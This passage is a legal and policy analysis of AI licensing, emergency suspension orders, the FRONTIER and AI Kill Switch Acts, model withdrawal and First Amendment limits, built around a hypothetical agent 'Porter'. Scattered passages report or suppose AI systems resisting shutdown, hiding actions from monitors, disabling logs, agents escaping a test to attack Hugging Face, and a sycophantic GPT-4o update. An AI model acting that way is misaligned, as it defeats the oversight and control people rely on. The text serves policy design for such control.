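In June 2026, officials used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, partly because there was no AI license to suspend. A licensing law would give an agency more choices. If the agency refuses Porter a license, Porter stays in the laboratory. Suspension pauses a license that Larkfield already holds, usually while someone investigates or repairs a fault. Revocation ends the license, and Larkfield must apply again. A recall removes copies of Porter already in use. Suspension and revocation can make it illegal to keep running Porter, but somebody still has to find and stop each copy.

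### Notice and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act sets fewer requirements for refusing a license than for taking one away. Section 558(c) of the act, in the official text on GovInfo, requires an agency to decide an application within a reasonable time and with due regard for the rights of everyone affected. Before the agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must also tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify doing so, then give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

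Suppose Larkfield's license gives it an hour to block any account that repeatedly attacks Porter's safeguards, and an inspector finds that Larkfield takes a day. The agency writes to Larkfield, Larkfield repairs the system, and the agency may take no further action. If Larkfield's managers knew about the delay and hid it, the agency could start revocation proceedings without a warning.

The rule fits less well when nobody has done anything wrong. A researcher might discover that Porter can help make a pathogen, even though it passed every test the agency set. Larkfield already complies with its license, so giving it a chance to comply would change nothing. The agency could use the safety exception to act quickly, but it would still need a legal ground for revocation. Under its rules for radioactive materials, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a license over newly revealed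 conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. The same rules repeat the notice requirement and its exceptions. If an AI licensing law lacked a similar ground, Larkfield could argue that it cannot lose a license whose terms it never broke.

### When a license becomes a protected interest

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and a license can count as property. Mark and Scher trace the test for when it does to *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the teacher had no right to a hearing because he could only hope for another year and had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. An applicant for an AI license would usually be in a similar position. Larkfield's position would be stronger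 if the law required the agency to approve every model that met fixed criteria. Mark and Scher also warn that a developer might claim an entitlement based on what it had already spent, so they want the law to specify when the entitlement begins.

Larkfield has much better protection once it holds a license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company may be entitled to a hearing on whether it was at fault before it loses a license.

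The balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much of a hearing the company gets. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. All of these could be large for Porter, because Larkfield might lose most of its income, the science of testing is weak enough to make mistakes likely, and the harm might be disastrous.

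In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. Mark and Scher cite cases that allowed this for diseased food, tax collection and enemy property in wartime, and expect courts to allow it for a dangerous model too. As a rough calculation, suppose a suspension costs Porter's customers $20 million a day and a hearing takes 30 days, so suspending first costs $600 million. If the evidence against Porter is right, each day of use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, or about 3% over the 30 days. An agency that thinks the evidence has a 5% chance of being right expects to lose about $1.5 billion by waiting, and should suspend first. At 1%, it expects to lose only $300 million and should hold the hearing first, but officials may not be able to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

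Mark and Scher suggest licenses that lapse unless the holder renews them, so that no company is permanently entitled to one. Section 558(c) weakens this idea because, when the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. A slow agency could therefore extend Porter's license for months without meaning to, unless Congress wrote an exception.

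### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would license private verifiers, does not license models, so there would be no model license to revoke. Section 8 would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also be partial, for example by cutting off only certain customers or applying only while a particular safeguard is missing.

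Porter is too small for the act to cover, but suppose Larkfield retrains it with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce then learns that criminals are using it to attack hospital networks.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The secretary makes a preliminary determination, notifies Larkfield and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for this, the secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix it promptly afterward. |
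| 0 | Larkfield receives a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. |
| 10 | Larkfield's last chance to request an expedited hearing. |
| 40 | The secretary's deadline for a decision, if Larkfield made its request on day 10. |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order. |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary renews it. |

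A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must apply them and attach the result. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts, but the act does not limit the number of renewals. The secretary may not issue a second provisional order based on the same facts.

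An early hearing can shorten the timetable. The provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before day 45, so if the decision came on day 20, the secretary would have until day 27 to issue a final order.

At the hearing, the government must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The act does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The secretary, whose order Larkfield would be challenging, may also choose the hearing officer.

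Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it when Larkfield meets them or the danger passes. Larkfield can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Ignoring an order could cost Larkfield up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Larkfield can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but not merely because the judge views the risk differently.

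Provisional orders get much less scrutiny. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review one until a final order has followed. An official who wanted to spoil a product launch could do so with a provisional order alone. If the secretary lets the order lapse on day 45, Larkfield may have lost a month and a half of sales without ever having a right to ordinary judicial review. The secretary must send Congress a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the act requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

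The act would limit executive power in another way. Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text includes the president, and a developer could sue over restrictions imposed by another route. This rule might have blocked the export order against Anthropic, but only if fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for it. Officials could have answered that they only wanted to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. The rule would also do little about a request like the one OpenAI received before it released GPT-5.6. A court can declare such a request unenforceable, but companies have other reasons to comply.

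### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different emergency bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

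The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. An incident qualifies if a system does one of the following:

- resists a lawful instruction to shut down
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
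- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

So the government can use the Kill Switch Act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it act on a prediction. An incident is easier to prove than a prediction, and some incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown, could serve as warnings before anyone was hurt. But if testers found that Porter could help someone make a pathogen, the homeland security secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting under the Kill Switch Act.

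A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is faster access to judges than the FRONTIER Act gives. But a Kill Switch order has no expiry date, so the company would have to win its case or persuade the secretary to lift it. The maximum fine for disobeying would be $20 million a day.

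*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic as the reasons for the bill. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, so the attack probably drew attention to the bill more than it shaped the wording.

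The bill probably would not have applied to either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was an attempt to complete the test. In Anthropic's case, the reported jailbreak fits none of the four descriptions.

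The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Because a new model had no revenue the year before, a literal reading exempts it during the months when its faults are most likely to be discovered. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

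By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January.

### Getting a model out of use

A model that runs only on Larkfield's computers is the easiest to withdraw. Software called a router sends each customer's request to one of many machines that hold a copy of Porter's weights. Larkfield can set the router to send new requests to an older version, cut off conversations in progress and then clear Porter from the machines. It would normally keep one copy of the weights under guard in case investigators need to find out what went wrong. The Kill Switch Act would require this.

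Larkfield may also sell Porter through cloud companies that run copies on their own machines, and a bank or an army might keep a copy on a private network with no internet connection. Larkfield cannot switch these copies off itself. It needs a list of every copy, a contract that requires each holder to stop using Porter on request, and some way of checking that they have stopped. It could also design each copy to stop working unless Larkfield renews its digital key every week, but a skilled customer who wanted to keep Porter might remove the key requirement.

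Versions made by other firms, such as Merrow's hotel-buying agent, further complicate withdrawal. A FRONTIER Act order would apply to versions made by changing the original weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, unless the order says otherwise. It would bind Larkfield, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that hosts Porter for Larkfield would probably be bound. Merrow might not be, if it had downloaded the weights and was running its business independently.

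An agent may be in the middle of a job when the order arrives. Porter, for example, may have paid for half a shipment, promised a customer delivery on Tuesday and scheduled another program to pay the rest. That program will still make the payment after Porter is stopped. Larkfield should therefore withdraw Porter's passwords and payment permissions before stopping it, then give a person a list of unfinished jobs. If the fault is harmless, Larkfield could let Porter reach a sensible stopping point, but if it suspects that Porter is evading control, the delay would give Porter more time to do damage.

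Once a model's weights are public, Larkfield can do little more than close the official download page and ask known hosts to delete their copies. An agency should therefore want stronger evidence before it approves the publication of weights than before it approves a hosted service.

### GPT-4o in April and August 2025

OpenAI has twice reversed a change to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people could use through ChatGPT. The first time, it withdrew an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had reached everyone by Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid disrupting the service.

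OpenAI took longer to recognize the problem than to remove the update. Its automated tests and small user trials had looked good before release, though some expert testers had felt something about the model was slightly off. An agency that relied on the same tests would probably have approved the update too.

In the second reversal, OpenAI restored a model it had withdrawn. On August 7, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, some because they had built GPT-4o into their work and others because they had grown attached to it. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

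Hardly anyone depended on the April update, because it was only a few days old and the version that replaced it was nearly identical. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. This suggests that a model gets harder to withdraw the longer people use it, and that an agency should watch a new model most closely in its first weeks. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August for commercial reasons, not in an emergency. Businesses could also keep using it through the API, so neither case shows what happens when thousands of firms lose their agents at once.

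The protests are also poor evidence that a model is safe, because users may like the very quality that makes it harmful. Users had often given a thumbs-up to the flattering answers that made the April version harmful.

### Making the power usable

Suspending Porter causes losses that everyone can see. At $20 million a day, a 45-day provisional order would cost customers $900 million. The official who issued it would be blamed if it was a mistake, but nobody could point to a disaster it had prevented. That makes it tempting to wait, and more so as more hospitals and shops depend on Porter. Larkfield's lawyers would certainly raise the effect on hospitals.

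Partial restrictions cause less disruption than a full withdrawal. If the danger comes from Porter's ability to run code, Larkfield could disable that and leave most shopkeepers with an agent that still answers customers and orders stock. Lieu (2026) objects in *AI is already too powerful* that Commerce had no such options in June, "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world." He describes his bill as restricting first and shutting down only as a last resort. The text does require a response proportionate to the incident, but the department would only have to consider a system of graduated measures, not adopt one.

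Lieu also compares the power with recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. Most owners of a recalled car keep driving it until a garage can repair it, but customers of a hosted model can lose it within minutes, so they need a substitute ready when it is withdrawn.

An older version of Porter is the obvious substitute, and the Kill Switch Act lists switching to an earlier version or a backup system among the measures to consider. But it may have the same fault, especially if the fault comes from training data both versions used, and Larkfield must have enough machines ready to run it. A hospital might do better to arrange a second supplier, provided that supplier's product is not also built on Porter.

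The agency could make a tested shutdown plan a condition of the license. A few times a year, Larkfield would move a small share of its customers to the substitute without warning and report how long it took and what broke. It would also practice revoking an agent's passwords mid-job. The drills would annoy customers, but they would reveal forgotten copies and missing contracts before an emergency.

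Triggers agreed in advance would help an official who is inclined to wait. For example, the license might require that Porter lose access to payments whenever a monitor detects it disabling its own logs. But if Porter does a million jobs a day, even a monitor that is wrong only once in 10 million jobs will raise a false alarm about every ten days. An automatic trigger should therefore stop only the agent involved and alert a person, who can decide whether to restrict the others. The trigger would also miss a model that had learned to avoid the monitor.

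Published triggers would also make political abuse harder, since a company could show that none of them applied. Existing constitutional law gives the company little help. Mark and Scher discuss a rule that protects even a single person or firm from unequal treatment. The rule applies only if the government has no rational basis for the difference, and an official can nearly always find some safety reason for treating two models differently. They advise agencies to document the evidence whenever they act against one developer and not its rivals.

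Letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days would best fix the FRONTIER Act's weakest point. The order could stay in force during the review, so the public would lose little protection if the danger was real. The government would have to give its reasons while the order still affected the company, instead of waiting until day 45 and letting the order lapse.

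## The free speech objection: licensing as prior restraint

A judge reviewing an order against Porter might first have to decide whether it restricts speech. The US First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. If an agency refused Larkfield a license, Larkfield's lawyers would call the refusal a prior restraint, the term Amodei used for his own testing plan in 2023.

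Challengers would have to show that the license controls something that counts as speech, and then that the law targets the speech and not what the product does. A court's rulings on these two points would determine how strong the government's reasons must be and which procedures the agency must follow.

### Source code

In the 1990s, the United States required a license to export encryption software, and putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein sued so that he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the license requirement as a prior restraint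 because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code for a course. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act,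 took a similar view of that law in 2022.

The main 2026 ruling on code concerned a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people files that program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or means to use for expression. As The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains, the company had to give facts showing that the regulated use of its files communicated ideas, and its complaint gave too few. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about when code is speech.

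Under the Third Circuit's rule, Larkfield would have to show who uses Porter's code to communicate, what they communicate and to whom, not just that Porter is made of code. Such communication is easy to show for a training algorithm that engineers write, discuss and teach, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect such algorithms. Most licensing proposals focus on the finished model and would not restrict these algorithms.

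### Weights

Nobody writes a model's weights, and Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that leading specialists needed months even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive if someone intends it to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand that message. Weights are numbers that nobody can read, so they seem to fail both parts of this test.

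Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which its publisher describes as a starting point for later work. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. But the *Bernstein* panel expressly left that question open, and the *Corley* court wrote that a novel encoded in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. Still, a novel expresses what its author has to say, and it is hard to identify anyone who is using Porter's weights to express something.

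An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, the government would need very strong reasons to restrict them. The argument is more persuasive for a model's output than for the model file, since a model of expressive activity is not necessarily expressive activity itself.

Two articles from the fall of 2026 are less encouraging for regulators than Mark and Scher's analysis. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and wants any regime that licenses them to include First Amendment protections either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight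 models. Mark and Scher expect courts to find that weights are unprotected, which would leave much more room. But they advise drafters to assume strong protection to avoid losing in court, so they and Vagle might write similar laws.

The free speech claim is stronger for some model weights than for others. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check a finding is using the weights to communicate, and could plead the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out. Larkfield would have more trouble making the claim if it published Porter mainly so that shops could run it.

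### Outputs

Porter's outputs look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) argues that they are nobody's. Developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, so a particular answer need not express what any person thinks. In examples from Lawfare's article on safety laws, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of an insect that OpenAI's engineers have probably never heard of, and can name a favorite Beatle whom neither the engineers nor the user would choose.

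Salib lists the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson among those who disagree. One of Volokh's arguments rests on the listener's right to receive speech, whoever the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign senders had no claim of their own, but the readers had a right to receive the material. A shopkeeper who asks Porter to explain Portuguese tax law could claim the same right. The digital rights group EFF also relies on this right, and adds that chatbot output often reflects the user's own instructions.

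In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) combines listeners' rights with the developer's right to editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Barthold argues that choosing training data and designing guardrails are similar choices. However, Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, finds that almost every justice in *Moody* doubted whether using AI tools to make such choices is protected speech. Editorial control therefore seems a riskier basis for Larkfield's case than listeners' rights.

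According to Lawfare's article, which takes Salib's side, a law on outputs may affect listeners, but courts often review such laws under a fairly lenient standard. If that is right, Larkfield could persuade a court that outputs deserve some protection and still lose.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, but would not hold at that stage that it was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

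Rulings later in 2026 came close to the question without answering it:

- In August, a judge refused to block a California law on personalized feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge called the feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. A feed selects other people's posts, though, while Porter writes its own text.
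- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Minnesota's ban on apps that create fake nude images. The judge ruled against it because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026).
- In September, a judge blocked a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political ads on First Amendment grounds, as Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, reports. The people who make such ads are speakers whatever tools they use, so the ruling does not help Larkfield much.

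### An agent's actions

When Porter pays a supplier, it produces a line of text that another program turns into a payment. Mark and Scher concede that this makes speech and conduct hard to separate, and Larkfield could argue that a rule against unauthorized payments is a rule about text.

The argument would probably fail. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold customers software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and promoted the signals as instructions to be followed without thinking. The Second Circuit upheld an order requiring the company to register as a trading adviser. The signals were words, but customers used them mechanically. Porter's payments are even less like speech, because no person reads the instruction before the money moves.

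*Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) suggests that a restriction on AI may raise serious free speech problems if it affects human speakers or audiences. People read Porter's product descriptions, but its attempt to guess a supplier's password has no human audience. An agency would therefore face much less legal risk in restricting Porter's access to payments and other people's networks than in restricting what it tells a customer.

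### A ban on speech or a rule about function

If a court decided that a license for Porter does affect speech, Larkfield would cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. Under the ruling, Minnesota could punish a libel after publication but could not stop future issues. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

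In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, because of the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart, in a separate opinion, would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A 1 in 1,000 chance that Porter causes a disaster would fall far short of that standard, however large the disaster.

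One modern precedent supports regulators. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher also point out that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while the evidence about catastrophic AI is more speculative.

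The government would answer that a license for Porter is more like a permit to use a park. Chicago required permits for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The rule was content-neutral, meaning that officials could refuse a permit because of a double booking or a danger to safety, but not because of what anyone planned to say.

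A content-neutral rule that burdens speech usually has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much regulation this test can allow. Congress had made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It found that keeping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users was an important interest unrelated to what those users said. The Court did not require proof that China had already misused the data, or that Congress had chosen the mildest remedy.

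This helps a licensing agency somewhat, because most of the dangers it worries about have not happened yet. But the court stressed how narrow its decision was, and it relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, whereas Larkfield is an American company. TikTok could also have stayed in business under a new owner, while Larkfield might have no way to sell Porter if an agency refused it a license.

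A test of whether Porter can break into a network measures what it does, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of its answer. Mark and Scher expect that courts could apply strict scrutiny to tests of the second kind. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and LawAI notes that laws rarely survive this standard. The ban on "material support" for terrorist groups did survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government apply the ban even to training in international law, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a license aimed at biological weapons could survive on similar reasoning, but that some judges might find one based on loss of control too abstract.

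The agency should therefore define forbidden content very precisely and avoid regulating opinions. American courts would strike down a test like China's for "core socialist values". Even a well-meant review of the document in which Larkfield sets out Porter's values would be risky, because, as Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher raise a subtler objection, that required safety training might accidentally shift a model's political leanings. The agency could at least measure this by asking the model political questions before and after the training.

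A standard can be constitutional even if it is difficult to meet. Lawfare's article discusses a test in which experts try to get a model to design a biological weapon, and acknowledges that a developer might have to shelve any model that failed. It compares this with a ban on fires during a drought, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. But according to the article, a court would probably strike down standards that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet. An agency that set a risk ceiling no current developer could meet would need records showing that it had chosen the figure for safety.

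### Three ways to release Porter

Larkfield's legal position would depend on how it released Porter. Publishing the weights may give it the strongest claim that the release is publication, because it would be distributing a file for anyone to copy and study, which resembles what Bernstein did with Snuffle. But the government would also have its best reason to require approval beforehand, since nobody can recall the file.

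With hosted access, Larkfield sells a service and keeps the model file. Its claim to be publishing something is weaker, but its customers' right to receive information is at its strongest, and they may sue as well. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued over the June shutdown of Anthropic's models because of the damage to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A customer in a similar case could add a claim based on its right to receive information. Because Larkfield can filter a hosted model or switch it off, a judge might also ask why the agency needed to block the whole product.

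If Porter acts for customers, the agency can limit those actions without restricting its conversations with them. Larkfield might then sell Porter as a chatbot while waiting for permission to let it spend money. Customers would still get most of the information they wanted, which helps the government under either standard of review.

Exceptions can also weaken the government's case. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the federal review framework's exemption for open-weight models apparently extends to capable Chinese models that many American startups use. If a licensing law had the same exemption, Larkfield could argue that Congress did not take the danger seriously, since anyone refused access to Porter could download a similar model.

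### Procedures that could save a license

In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure gave too little protection to speech. Under the ruling, a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court quickly and prove that the law does not protect it. Any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the decision must come promptly. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court added that a permit law needs narrow, objective and definite standards.

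Neutral permit schemes face fewer procedural requirements. In *Thomas*, the Court did not require Chicago to go to court or carry the burden of proof, though the city still needed clear standards and its refusals were open to review. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sex shops and similar businesses, the main opinion kept the requirements of a prompt decision and prompt court review but would not have made the city start the lawsuit.

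Suppose Congress gives an agency 30 days to review Porter. In one version of the law, the criteria are public, for instance that Porter must fail to break into a specified kind of defended network. In the other version, the criteria are secret.

| Safeguard | 30 days, published criteria | 30 days, secret criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Definite standards | Met, if the criteria are specific enough for Larkfield to predict the result | Not met, because Larkfield cannot know what it must show |
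| Prompt decision | Probably met, if testing counts toward the 30 days | Doubtful, because officials can ask for more evidence without saying why it matters |
| Prompt court review | A judge can compare the test results with the criteria | A judge would have to read the criteria in private, without Larkfield's lawyers |
| Burden on the government | The agency can carry it by proving that Porter failed a known test | The agency can hardly carry it in open court |

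Thirty days is close to the legal limit, judging by earlier cases. Chicago's park permits took at most 28 days. In 1968, the Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film licensing system, which could take 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. Dallas had a 30-day limit, but the city did not have to issue a license until inspectors approved the building, and the lack of a deadline for inspectors was enough to make the scheme unconstitutional. An AI agency would have the same problem if its 30 days began only after an outside laboratory had finished testing.

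A time limit short enough to satisfy a court may be too short for a full set of tests. A 90-day deadline would be safer for a license that covers only Porter's actions than for one that covers publication of its weights.

Officials have a fair reason to keep some details secret, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass. The agency could publish the standard and hide the particular tasks, as schools do with exams. After a refusal, it could show Larkfield the tasks Porter failed and replace them with new ones. Classified evidence is a harder problem. In the TikTok case, the government offered the Supreme Court secret evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, and the court decided without it.

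These rules could apply even if a review were called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, asked for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of informal censorship.

The hardest safeguard for licensing's supporters to accept is the burden of proof, which *Freedman* places on the government. An inconclusive finding like METR's on Anthropic's models would therefore lead to approval. Congress could reduce this problem by using two procedures. Larkfield would carry the burden if it wanted Porter to make payments or enter other people's systems, because its speech claim there is weak. To stop Larkfield from publishing the weights, the agency would have to go to court within 30 days and prove its case. *Freedman*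 allows a short restraint while the judge decides, so Larkfield could not make the case moot by posting the weights on day 31.

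## How much power Congress can give a licensing agency

Even if a license requirement for Porter survived every free speech challenge, Larkfield could argue that the agency had no lawful power to impose it. Larkfield might claim that Congress violated the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving an agency the lawmaking power that the Constitution assigns to Congress. Or it might claim that Congress never clearly authorized the agency to require a license. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance.

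A law can survive one of these objections and fail the other, though people often confuse them. If Congress let an agency ban any AI system for any reason, Congress's intent would be clear, but a court might find the grant of power too broad. If an agency tried to license Porter under an old law on telephone equipment, the law might grant only narrow power, but a court would doubt that Congress had meant it to cover AI.

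Both arguments became easier to make in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide for themselves what it means. According to Mark and Scher, judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. So if a law required a new license after a "substantial modification" but didn't define the phrase, the agency could not count on winning if Larkfield disputed the phrase's meaning. Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly telling the agency to define the phrase. A court would then check that the definition was reasonable and within the limits Congress had set.

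### The intelligible principle

Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave decisions to an agency if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the majority explained that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935.

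The 2025 case concerned a fund that pays for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Phone companies must contribute, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit, argued that this amounted to a tax without a limit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, said Congress did not have to name a maximum sum, because the law allowed the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient" for the program and described whom the program should serve and what kinds of service it should provide.

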